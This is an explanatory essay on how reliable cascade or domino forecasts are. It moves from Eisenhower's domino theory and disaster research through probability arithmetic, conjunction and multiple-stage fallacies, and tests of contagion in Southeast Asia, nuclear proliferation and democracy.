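# How Reliable Are Forecasts That One Technological Failure Will Set Off Many?

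## What is a chain-of-consequences forecast?

A chain-of-consequences forecast, or cascade forecast, is a prediction that one failure will cause a second, the second a third, and so on to a large harm. People make these forecasts in foreign policy, power grid planning, bank regulation and, more recently, arguments about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The forecasts usually come with a proposal to stop the first failure now so that the rest will not follow.

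The best-known example dates from 7 April 1954, when a reporter asked the US president, Dwight D. Eisenhower, why Indochina mattered to the "free world". France was then losing a war there against the communist-led Viet Minh. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) cited the region's tin, tungsten and rubber, the people who would pass under a dictatorship, and what he called the "falling domino" principle. If the first domino in a row is knocked over, he said, what will happen to the last is "the certainty that it will go over very quickly". His dominoes were Indochina, Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia. He said their loss would outflank the defensive line of islands through Japan, Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Philippines, and threaten Australia and New Zealand. Japan would lose a region it traded with and have only the communist countries to turn to. He called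 the possible consequences "incalculable". His answer gave the domino theory its name, and according to Cornell University Press' *Indochina and the Domino Theory*, it served as a rationale for American intervention for the rest of the Cold War.

### The parts of the argument

The trigger is the first failure in the chain, here a communist victory in Indochina. A link is a step in which one failure causes the next, such as the loss of Indochina bringing down Burma. Each link has a link probability, the chance that the step happens given that all the steps before it have happened. Eisenhower gave no figures for these probabilities. The likelihood of the whole chain is the product of its link probabilities, so a forecaster needs the chance that Thailand falls once Indochina and Burma have fallen, which may be far higher than the chance that it falls in an ordinary year.

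He also said little in April 1954 about why one country's fall would cause the next. He had been more specific eight months earlier, in a speech to state governors that appears in the *Pentagon Papers*, the US Defense Department's own history of its involvement in Vietnam. In that speech he argued from military geography. Without Indochina, he said, the Malay Peninsula would be "scarcely defensible", Burma would be too weak to hold, and India would be outflanked. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, gave a different reason on 29 March 1954, saying that communist forces that won Indochina would surely go on to attack its neighbours. A listener could accept the claim about terrain and doubt the one about communist intentions, or the reverse, but the image of a row of dominoes doesn't show which is meant.

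The domino image also leaves out stopping points, which are barriers, reserves or human responses that end the spread. Eisenhower described one on 12 May 1954, after the French had lost their stronghold at Dien Bien Phu. When asked whether Southeast Asia could do without Indochina, he replied that a regional alliance was meant to build the row of dominoes so that they "can stand the fall of one". In that case, the probability of each link depends on what the other countries do in the meantime, and the last domino may not fall.

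Stopping points can fail too, so a careful forecast includes the probability that each one will fail. The United Kingdom, for example, requires hospitals to keep generators and 11 days' supply of diesel in case of a power cut. Yet Alexander and Pescaroli (2019), in *What are cascading disasters?*, report that few of these generators are adequately tested, many are poorly maintained, and few can run at full speed for long.

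The forecast becomes a call for action when it includes the claim that acting now will break the chain. "It must be blocked now," Eisenhower told the governors in 1953, and he described $400 million for the French war effort as the cheapest way to do it. Dulles conceded that "united action" might carry serious risks, but thought them far smaller than the risks that would come a few years later without it. Both men were making a claim about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, and neither quantified it. Such claims are hard to check because, when a government acts and the spread never comes, the action may have prevented it or may have been needless.

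### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which an earlier failure causes each later one. Suppose a pipe bursts in an upstairs flat. Water comes through the ceiling below and shorts the fuse box, the freezer loses power, and the food in it spoils. Now suppose instead that the electricity fails along the whole street and food spoils in every freezer. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause produces several failures and none of them causes another.

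Failures that form a chain and failures that share a cause call for different remedies. In the case of the burst pipe, a waterproof cover on the fuse box would have broken a link in the chain, and a neighbour's freezer would have served as a reserve. Neither helps in the street-wide power cut, when the neighbour's freezer is warm as well. Breaking a link does nothing against a shared cause, so the remedy is to act on that cause or keep a reserve that does not depend on it, such as a bag of ice.

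The distinction matters especially to nuclear engineers, because they protect reactors by installing multiple copies of the same safety equipment. Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014) defines the term as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components in the same manner through a single event or cause. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a 1995 technical note, reports that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and criticizes inconsistent use of the term. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers them significant contributors to the unavailability of safety systems. Their frequency is hard to estimate because they are rare. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to share records of them.

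Eisenhower's dominoes can be read both ways. If the fall of Indochina itself weakened Thailand, the process would be contagion, the spread of political or financial trouble from one state or firm to another. If Chinese and Soviet support for revolts instead threatened each country separately, the countries might still fall one after another, although none had caused the next to fall. The order in which they fell would therefore not show which explanation was correct. Under the second explanation, holding Indochina would do little for Thailand. Dulles's speech of March 1954 contains elements of both. He warned of what the victors would do next, and he also said that Chinese and Soviet propagandists had made plain their aim of dominating all of Southeast Asia.

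Many real events combine a common-cause failure with a cascade. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull grounded civil aviation at 70% of Europe's airports for almost a week. This was a common-cause failure, since one airport's closure did not close the others. The closures then set off a cascade, in which Alexander and Pescaroli list eight and a half million stranded passengers, a shortage of hotel rooms and ground transport, transplant bone marrow that could not be flown, and heavy losses for growers who depended on air freight. Better plans for moving bone marrow by road would have prevented one of these consequences without reopening any airports.

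### Why real cascades do not fall in a line

Alexander and Pescaroli, disaster researchers at University College London, accept that a line of dominoes is the simplest analogy for a cascade, but they think it is a poor model. In *A definition of cascading disasters and cascading effects* (2015), they set out to go beyond it. They define cascading disasters as extreme events whose effects build up over time and generate unexpected secondary events of strong impact, according to *Cascading Disasters*, a glossary entry from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. These secondary events tend to be at least as serious as the original one, and failures of buildings, services or emergency planning can make them worse.

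This picture differs from a row of dominoes in two ways. It can branch, because a failure may have several direct consequences, which may act on one another. It can also amplify the damage. Alexander and Pescaroli (2021) list "escalation points" among the components of a cascading disaster. These are places where several weaknesses overlap and a secondary effect becomes a new source of damage. Their main example is the Tōhoku disaster of March 2011 in Japan. The earthquake killed about 100 people, so its direct damage gave little indication of the danger that followed. The tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360 people and led to the release of radiation at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the clean-up may take half a century.

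Branching makes intervention harder to plan, because breaking one link may leave other routes to the same harm. It also makes it necessary to measure the propagation rate, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. This rate is one in a row of dominoes until the row ends, but in a branching network it can be higher, so that failures multiply, or lower, so that they tend to die out.

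How often cascades happen depends partly on what counts as one, and official definitions vary. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, another entry in the same glossary, collects several. A German government definition requires only that each event cause the next and that all of them go back to the same initial event. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for power grids, uses the word only for an uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another that cannot be confined to an area determined in advance. A sequence that stops after three steps is therefore a cascade under the German definition but may not be under the North American one. Pescaroli and Alexander's definition of a cascading disaster goes further and comes close to requiring a serious outcome. That is reasonable for people who study disasters, but a collection of cascading disasters cannot show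 how often a trigger leads to one, because it leaves out the cases where the failure did not spread. This problem is called selection on the outcome.

### How forecasters put a chain together

Researchers build these chains from expert judgement, records of past events or simulation, and often draw the result as a diagram of what depends on what. In *Common cascade risk models and how to build them*, Hill, Gibson and Pickford (2023) reviewed 13 studies of cascading effects from natural hazards for a British climate security group. They classified eight as empirical, three as using simulation and two as relying on experts.

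One of the expert studies drew on interviews with 17 specialists in food, energy and water after the 2013 floods in Boulder, Colorado. The researchers turned the answers into two maps, one of physical infrastructure and one of social institutions. This is probably the only workable method where data are scarce, but interviews, like workshops, can identify only the dependencies that participants know about or can imagine.

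Empirical studies examine past events. One used weather, water and fire records for Europe from 1990 to 2018 to tabulate which hazards followed which, and how often. Such records can give a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases. The review includes a study of a single disaster, a 2005 snowstorm in the Münsterland region of Germany, which researchers pieced together from newspaper articles, reports and interviews and drew as a network. A study of one disaster can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it occurs.

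Simulations apply an imagined shock to a model of the system. A study of Hurricane Michael, which struck the United States in 2018, combined data on roads, hospitals, power lines and mobile phone masts to estimate where services would fail. Another study simulated the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand and left out data from after the event so that knowledge of the outcome would not bias the results. This precaution is sensible because modellers who know what happened can adjust a model until it produces the same result.

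Hill and her co-authors also adapt the domino image to branching chains. They suggest that when a line of dominoes splits into several parallel lines, a planner should look for the one domino whose removal would keep all of them standing or, if that fails, settle for three lines falling instead of four.

### Three questions inside the word "reliable"

People who ask whether a cascade forecast is reliable may be asking whether its probability is accurate, whether it predicts the right path, or whether it is useful for making a decision. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another.

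The question about probability is whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with clear outcomes. Weather forecasters make hundreds a year, but a president forecasts the fall of Southeast Asia once, and the wording may be too vague to score. Eisenhower applied the word "certainty" to the toy dominoes. He said only that there "could" be a beginning of a disintegration among the countries, and he spoke of a "possible sequence of events". Under Secretary of State Smith agreed later that month that the domino picture was a good description, and then called Burma and Thailand "threatened" and the Malay Peninsula "exposed". Thailand never became communist, but a defender of the forecast can still say that it was threatened.

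A forecast may also be right about the harm but wrong about how it happens. If a hospital prepares for a cyberattack on its power supply and a flood cuts the power instead, the predicted blackout still occurs, but the hospital has spent its money on the wrong defence. This is especially likely with long chains, because there is often less evidence for the later steps. A British parliamentary briefing quoted by Hill and colleagues traces one such chain from the heatwave, drought and wildfires of 2010 in western Russia. In its account, 17% of the wheat harvest was lost, Russia banned exports, world prices rose sharply, and political unrest followed in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. The early steps are easy to document, but the briefing describes the sequence as only "one of many factors" in the last step, the Arab Spring of 2011. That gives little indication of what a government could have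 prevented by keeping Russian wheat on the market.

Whether a forecast is good enough to justify an action depends on how much harm or expense the action would bring and whether it would work. A well-calibrated 5% chance that a hospital will lose both mains power and its generator is ample reason to test the generator, but the same probability would be a weak case for a war. Eisenhower seems to have separated his forecast from his decision. According to the Miller Center's *America's Vietnam*, the day before he spoke of dominoes at a news conference, he told the National Security Council that there was "no possibility whatever" of unilateral American intervention in Indochina, and at the news conference he said that no nation should try to handle the matter alone. Even a confident forecast of what would follow from inaction doesn't show what would follow from acting. Predicting that would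 probably require another chain of consequences, with its own link probabilities and stopping points.

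## How does the likelihood of a chain follow from its links?

The probability of a chain is the product of its link probabilities. For two events, A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Each further link multiplies the chain's probability by another factor. Suppose a flood reaches an electricity substation, and a forecaster wants to know the chance that patients in a nearby hospital will die as a result. The figures here are invented. There is a 0.5 chance that the substation shuts down. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that the hospital's generator fails, then a 0.3 chance that the ward's batteries run out before the power returns, and then a 0.2 chance that staff cannot move the patients in time. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.012, or 1.2%, chance that patients die this way.

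Engineers often draw a sequence like this as an event tree. The tree starts at the trigger and splits at each link into one branch where the step happens and one where the chain stops. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome it leads to.

| How the flood ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The substation keeps running | 0.5 | 50% |
| The power fails, but the generator works | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
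| The generator fails, but the batteries last | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 14% |
| The batteries run out, but staff move the patients | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 4.8% |
| Patients die | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 1.2% |

The probabilities of the endings add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks 1.2% is too low has to say which of the other endings is less likely than the table shows. The 1.2% is the chance of deaths once the flood has reached the substation. If a flood reaches the substation about once in 20 years, the chance of deaths in any one year is about 0.06%.

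Small errors in the probabilities of the links multiply into a large error for the chain. Raising each link by 0.1 gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6%, three times the original figure. Lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.24%. Few people could justify choosing 0.4 over 0.3 or 0.5 for a generator they have never seen tested, so the plausible range for this chain spans a factor of 15. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but someone who overestimates one link out of alarm probably overestimates the others too.

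### Links that depend on one another

Multiplying estimates of how often each step happens in general gives the likelihood of the whole chain only if the steps are independent. Steps are independent when one makes the next neither more nor less likely.

Suppose a power system is under stress half the time, say because of cold weather, and calm the other half. Each of three links has a probability of 0.9 under stress and 0.1 in calm conditions. Each link's average probability is 0.5, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the chain's probability is 72.9% under stress and 0.1% in calm conditions, which averages to 36.5%, almost three times as high.

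The product rule still holds here if the forecaster uses the probability of each link given the failures before it. The first link has a probability of 0.5. After the first failure, there is a 90% chance that the system is under stress, so the second link has a probability of 0.82. After two failures, stress is nearly certain, and the probability of the third link rises to 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5% again. The cold weather may cause all three failures, so a long run of failures can be quite likely even if none causes the next.

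Dependence can also make a chain less likely, because an early failure may alert people who can stop the later ones. Eisenhower's regional alliance was supposed to work this way. If operators respond to the first failure by cutting the probability of each of the other two links from 0.5 to 0.2, the chain's probability falls from 12.5% to 2%. Forecasters have to know whether early failures weaken the system or prompt people to protect it, and they can't learn that from the average frequency of each step.

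### Several routes to the same harm

A harm can be much more likely than any one chain that leads to it. If there are ten independent routes to the hospital deaths, each with a probability of 1.2%, the chance that none of them happens is 0.988^10, or 88.6%, which leaves an 11.4% chance of deaths. Showing that each route is improbable therefore doesn't show that the harm is improbable. Closing one route would lower the chance of deaths only to 10.3%.

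Real routes tend to overlap. If all ten share their first three links and differ only in the last, the probability of deaths is about 5.4%, and breaking any one of the shared links blocks every route. If the ten routes are the same route described in ten ways, the probability is still 1.2%. People who add up the probabilities of routes therefore need to check for overlap first.

### Why detailed stories seem likelier than their parts

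Adding a step to a chain can never make it more probable, because the longer chain requires everything the shorter one does and the added step as well. Yet people often judge the longer version more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

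Their test of professional forecasters is closer to a cascade forecast. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the pull of very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters also put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

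Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so the contradiction is between the groups, not within any one person's answers. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that people who never saw the invasion mentioned could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", so that misreading cannot explain the result. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to provoke the error and said that the results do not show how common it is. However, *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* reports that hundreds of studies have examined such judgements and that the error appears in a wide range of populations, not just among the students and analysts they tested.

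A plausible causal link seems to be enough to make people judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the age described a different, unrelated man, and so could not help explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%. They suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. If so, one strong link can make a whole chain seem likely. For example, a forecaster may reasonably think that an invasion of Poland would cause a break in diplomatic relations, and then forget how unlikely the invasion is.

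Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) suggest instead, in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, that people often average the probabilities of the two events. Someone who gives one event a 60% chance and another 20% would then give the pair about 40%, although the chance of both happening cannot exceed 20%. Their experiments found violations of this limit, but averaging can't explain every case, because in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a runner's times, 48% of students ranked a combination above both of its parts.

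Fairly simple changes to the question reduce the error. In another version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, and 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The share fell to 31% when respondents first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when they answered in numbers of men out of 100, and to 11% with both changes. A forecaster can also use counts in an event tree by imagining 1,000 floods. In the hospital example, 500 of them cut the power, 200 of those also knock out the generator, 60 of those cause an outage that outlasts the batteries, and 12 of those kill patients.

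### Unpacking an event

People also tend to judge an event more probable when its description lists several ways it could happen, even though only one of them has to. For example, they tend to give "a blackout caused by a storm, a cyberattack, faulty equipment or anything else" a higher probability than "a blackout", although both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler reported this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They also reported that people judge an event less probable when the description lists what might happen instead.

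The higher figure might sometimes be more accurate, if the list reminds people of a route they had forgotten. A medical survey, *Medicine in words and numbers*, suggests that such reminders don't fully explain the increase. Participants assigned probabilities to competing diagnoses, exactly one of which had to be correct. Their figures added up to more than 100%, so at least some were too high, and the excess was greater when the list split "other" into separate diagnoses. A warning that lists many ways for a technology to fail could raise readers' estimates in the same way, even without new evidence.

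Adding a probability to each route can have the opposite effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines an earlier finding that people rate an outcome as less likely after learning the routes to it and the probability of each. Across six experiments, a small proportion of participants gave very low answers, which accounted for at least part of the effect, and some participants had not realised what the total was. Helping people understand the figures reduced the effect. An agency that publishes ten routes at 1.2% each should therefore also print the combined figure of 11%.

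### The multiple-stage fallacy

The conjunction experiments seem to favour breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, argues that this often gives a figure that is far too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes his argument and replies to it.

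Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people fail to condition each stage on the ones before it. In his example, the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage yields a 1.6% chance of surviving all six. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Likewise, in the stressed power system, each step that happens is evidence about the next. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

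He also thinks that people overlook alternative routes and avoid extreme probabilities. If a chain has eight links, each with a true probability of 95%, the whole chain has a probability of 66%. A forecaster who puts each link at 80% because he is reluctant to go higher will get 17%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

Trump won the nomination, but one surprising result is weak evidence against a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. jefftk answers that he conditioned each step on the earlier ones and knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to invent obstacles. He agrees that it is hard to imagine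 the earlier steps fully, and takes this as a reason to trust such predictions less. He also concedes that his first version had so many "other" categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%, which looks like unpacking applied to the reasons for failure.

His best evidence for the method comes from conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people will go on from each step to the next, for example from visiting a website to buying something. He says multiplying these shares works fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. It probably does, but a business can count its customers at every step, and nobody has comparable counts of what happens after the third country in a domino chain falls. The same problem affects estimates of AI catastrophe that forecasters make by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages.

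### Telling the two errors apart

How a forecaster arrived at a figure suggests which way it may be wrong. If the forecaster judged a vivid story as a whole, the figure is more likely to be too high because of the conjunction fallacy, while multiplying many cautious guesses is more likely to make it too low. The same chain can produce both errors, so an official may find a scenario frightening when it is described at a briefing but negligible when its probability is calculated in a spreadsheet.

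The conjunction fallacy is the easier of the two to prove. As in Istanbul, one group can estimate the probability of the final harm while another estimates the probability of the full chain ending in that harm. If the second group's estimate is higher, the estimates are inconsistent, whether or not the harm occurs.

The multiple-stage fallacy leaves no such contradiction, because a very low product may be correct. One check is to ask the forecaster directly for the chance that two neighbouring links both happen, and compare it with the product of the separate figures. If there is a large gap, the forecaster doesn't really believe one or the other. Another check is to ask what the forecaster would expect next if the earlier failures had just happened. If the answer is the same as for an ordinary day, that is a warning sign, unless there is a reason to think the links are independent. A third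 check is to ask whether every step is necessary. Patients could die from an oxygen pump failure while the generator was still running, and a calculation that requires the generator to fail would miss those deaths.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Even a forecaster who avoids both errors will be unsure about the links, which makes it harder to sum up the chain in one number. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that a region's infrastructure is tightly connected, so that each of three links has a probability of 90%, and a 60% chance that it is loosely connected, so that each has a probability of 10%. The chain's probability is then either 72.9% or 0.1%. Her median, the value with half of her belief on either side, is 0.1%. Her mean, which weights each value by how strongly she believes it, is about 29%.

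If she had to bet on whether the chain would happen, she should use the mean, because a 40% chance of a 72.9% risk is on its own a 29% risk. The median indicates what the chain's probability most plausibly is, which she thinks is tiny. If one report gave the mean and another gave the median, they could seem to disagree completely, although both would describe the same beliefs.

The gap tends to widen as more uncertain factors are multiplied together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where they consider why people see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. In a simplified example, they multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, which implies about 100 civilisations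 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and almost no chance that the galaxy is empty. When they instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

Both methods give an average of 100 civilisations. But with random draws, occasional cases in which most of the factors are high raise the average well above the typical case. The median chance per star is roughly one in 11 billion, less than a tenth of the mean. Sandberg and colleagues found a far larger gap when they recombined published estimates for the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The mean was 53 million, the median was 100, and 30% of the results were below one.

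In the nine-factor example, the factors' uncertainties are independent, so they widen the range of results without changing the mean. If the same uncertainty affects several links, the mean rises. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two valves in a safety system that fails only if neither opens. The mean estimate of each valve's failure probability is 0.0015, and multiplying the two means gives about 2.3 in a million. But engineers estimate both probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. Allowing for this raises the mean to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. This increase comes from the shared data and can occur even if the valves have no physical connection,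 so under the guidance, analysts account for common-cause failures separately.

Cascade forecasts can have the same problem when the forecaster relies on one theory for every link. If an official bases all of his link probabilities on the belief that neighbouring states imitate one another, an error in that belief affects them all.

Nuclear regulators mostly compare the mean with their safety limits. Drouin and colleagues cite an earlier Commission paper, which found that the mean in typical plant studies is around the 70th to 80th percentile, above most of the values the analysts consider plausible. They prefer the mean partly because it reflects the uncertainty in the model, but caution that no single figure conveys the whole distribution. The mean is also sensitive to the worst case, for which there may be little evidence. If the forecaster in the infrastructure example lowers the probability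 she gives to tight connections from 40% to 10%, her mean falls from 29% to about 7%, while her median stays at 0.1%.

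## Do failures of one state spread to its neighbours?

Eisenhower's successors repeated his domino theory. In September 1963 a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he doubted that the rest of Southeast Asia would follow if South Vietnam fell, and Kennedy said he believed it would. In February 1965 Lyndon B. Johnson said that if the communists took South Vietnam, "they take Thailand, they take Indonesia, they take Burma", and then come back to the Philippines. The marines who landed at Danang on 8 March were the first American combat troops sent to South Vietnam, as Coleman and Selverstone recount in *Lyndon B. Johnson and the Vietnam War*.

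The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had already given Johnson a different forecast in 1964, according to HISTORY.com's *CIA report challenges "domino theory"* (2009). He had asked whether the rest of the region would "necessarily fall" if Laos and South Vietnam came under North Vietnamese control. The CIA's analysts answered that probably no other country would quickly become communist, with the possible exception of Cambodia. They expected the loss of Vietnam to affect all the countries of the Far East directly and at the same time, which would make it a common cause rather than the first link in a chain from one country to the next. They added that any further spread would take time and that much could change in the meantime.

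### The record in Southeast Asia

In 1975 communists took power in Cambodia, South Vietnam and Laos. None of the other four countries on Johnson's list followed. The CIA's forecast was much more accurate, since Cambodia was the only country besides South Vietnam and Laos that the agency had thought might fall.

The order of events doesn't fit a chain that starts in Saigon. The Khmer Rouge captured the Cambodian capital on 17 April, 13 days before Saigon fell, and the Pathet Lao completed its takeover of Laos in December. Both movements had roots in the Viet Minh and support from North Vietnam, so a shared sponsor explains the three collapses at least as well as contagion does. The victors also soon fought each other. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later. C. P. Fitzgerald had argued in 1965, as the geographer Patrick O'Sullivan notes, that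 old rivalries among the region's peoples were a more important source of conflict than communism.

Before they went to war, officials could have learned from China, whose fall to communism in 1949 had not set off a rapid series of others, as the historian Edwin Moïse points out in *The Domino Theory*. Burma had a long, nearly undefended border with China, a territorial dispute with it and roads that could carry Chinese military supplies, yet its government did not seem about to fall. Indochina had about 5% of China's population, barely touched Burma and had no military roads leading there. Eisenhower still named Burma as one of the dominoes that Indochina would knock over, and Moïse finds that no proponent of the theory ever explained why Indochina's fall would affect Burma more than China's had.

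Worrying about neighbours had some basis. According to Moïse, every state under communist rule at the time of the war, apart from Cuba and the Soviet Union, had bordered communist territory when it turned communist. But this evidence is selected on the outcome, because it leaves out countries like Burma, which had a communist neighbour and did not become communist.

Moïse thinks the domino theory rested mainly on perceptions. According to the theory, if the United States gave up Indochina, its enemies would attack elsewhere and its friends would lose heart. These effects don't require a shared border, so a test confined to Southeast Asia could miss them. The writer Michael Lind argues that the theory failed in the region but that communist or socialist regimes came to power in a global wave that included Angola, Mozambique, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. The timing is suggestive, but several of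 these countries were Portuguese colonies that became independent after a 1974 coup in Lisbon, which had little to do with Vietnam.

Moïse also describes the theory as a call to action more than a prediction. Its advocates claimed that the country under threat was always the best place to stop the communists, and that stopping them in the next one would be harder or hopeless. Communists were by definition strong in the threatened country, so the advocates kept arguing that they would be easier to stop where they were strong than where they were weak.

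### Did the war buy time?

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore during the war, and Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, defended the forecast. They argued that American intervention gave the region's non-communist states time to consolidate and grow richer, so that by 1975 they could withstand the fall of Vietnam. According to O'Sullivan, Henry Kissinger wrote in 1994 that the theory might have been valid after all, and cited Lee's opinion.

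This is right only if the link probabilities were high in 1965 and the war made them much lower by 1975. The CIA's analysts thought they were already low in 1964. The biggest change came in Indonesia, where from late 1965 the army destroyed the Communist Party in a campaign of mass killing. McGeorge Bundy, Rostow's predecessor, believed that a domino effect had been a real possibility in the 1950s and early 1960s, and that these events made it less likely. According to O'Sullivan, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they refuted the theory. On either view, most of the fighting in Vietnam came after the danger had peaked.

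Indonesia's generals might not have dared to act without American troops nearby, as a defender can argue, but other outside help may have mattered more. *The Vietnam War and the Regional Context* describes how anticommunist elites rose to power with American help in Thailand and the Philippines, and with British help in Malaya and Singapore. It also holds that the United States, Britain and their local allies influenced the events that led to the army's takeover in Indonesia. If so, intervention may well have kept some countries from falling to communism, but much of it took place outside Vietnam and cost far less than the war.

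### Forecasts of nuclear proliferation

Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. China had tested a weapon by 1970 and India a nuclear device by 1975. Counting Israel, which most experts believe had built weapons by then, there were seven nuclear powers in 1975 and nine in 2023.

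However, he forecast that this would happen unless efforts to stop it succeeded. Those efforts included the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s. People who defend the forecast say that it prompted the policies that kept it from coming true. South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence for that, because both had begun work and stopped under pressure. Sweden is weaker evidence, since it had the means to build a bomb and gave up the idea amid strong opposition at home.

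Nuclear weapons spread through Asia in something like a chain. India feared China's weapons and Pakistan feared India's, and when India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan held its first tests within the month. But the spread took decades, and each step was between rivals that had fought a war. After North Korea's first test in 2006, many people expected Japan and South Korea to follow, but neither did in the next ten years. Both had American protection, a barrier to further spread that Pakistan lacked.

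### How much democracy crosses a border?

The domino theory of the 1950s was about a handful of countries in one region. In *The Democratic Domino Theory*, Leeson and Dean (2009) tested the same idea on more than 130 countries over a century and a half. They studied the spread of democracy instead of communism, partly because George W. Bush had used a similar argument for the invasion of Iraq, predicting in 2003 that a free Iraq would be a "watershed event in the global democratic revolution".

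Their data give each country a score for every year from −10, total autocracy, to +10, total democracy. They measured how each score changed over four-year periods and asked whether it tended to move with the average change among the countries that share a border with it. An ordinary regression gives biased answers when countries influence one another, so they used spatial models, which allow changes to flow in both directions across every border. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

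change in a country's democracy = a constant + ρ × average change among its neighbours + other factors

Leeson and Dean estimated that a country "catches" about 11% of its neighbours' changes (ρ ≈ 0.11). Their estimate was about 8% for the period since 1851 and between 10% and 17% for the 1990s.

An effect of this size fades quickly. If each country in a row passes on 11% of any change in its score to the next, a ten-point rise in the first country raises the second's score by 1.1 points, the third's by 0.12 and the fourth's by 0.013.

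This calculation simplifies their model by ignoring the change that flows back towards the start, which adds little when ρ is this small, and by assuming that only one neighbour affects each country. In the model, the 11% applies to the average change across all of a country's neighbours, so a country in the middle of a row, with two neighbours, would take on only 5.5% of a change in either. Leeson and Dean imagine the United States falling seven points, to Iran's level of democracy in the late 1990s. Canada, whose only neighbour is the United States, would fall by 0.77 points. Mexico, which also borders Guatemala and Belize, would fall by 0.26.

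Even 11% may be too high as a measure of contagion. When they allowed for each year's worldwide events and for permanent differences between countries, most of their estimates dropped to about 5% or less, although two stayed at 10% to 12%. They argue that reverse causality is not a concern because countries can't choose where they are, but a regional common cause could still make neighbours change together. When Moscow loosened its grip on Eastern Europe in 1989, several neighbouring countries became more democratic together, and allowing for worldwide events would not fully remove that effect.

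But an average can hide a few large effects. A figure of 11% could mean that every country changes a little when its neighbours do, or that one in nine changes as much as its neighbours and the rest don't change at all. These results therefore count against expecting a democratic wave after any particular revolution, but they don't show that waves never happen. An intervention like the one in Iraq might also fail to establish democracy in the first country, leaving nothing to spread. Leeson and Dean cite several studies finding that most American attempts to impose democracy abroad have failed.

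### Coups, protests and collapsing states

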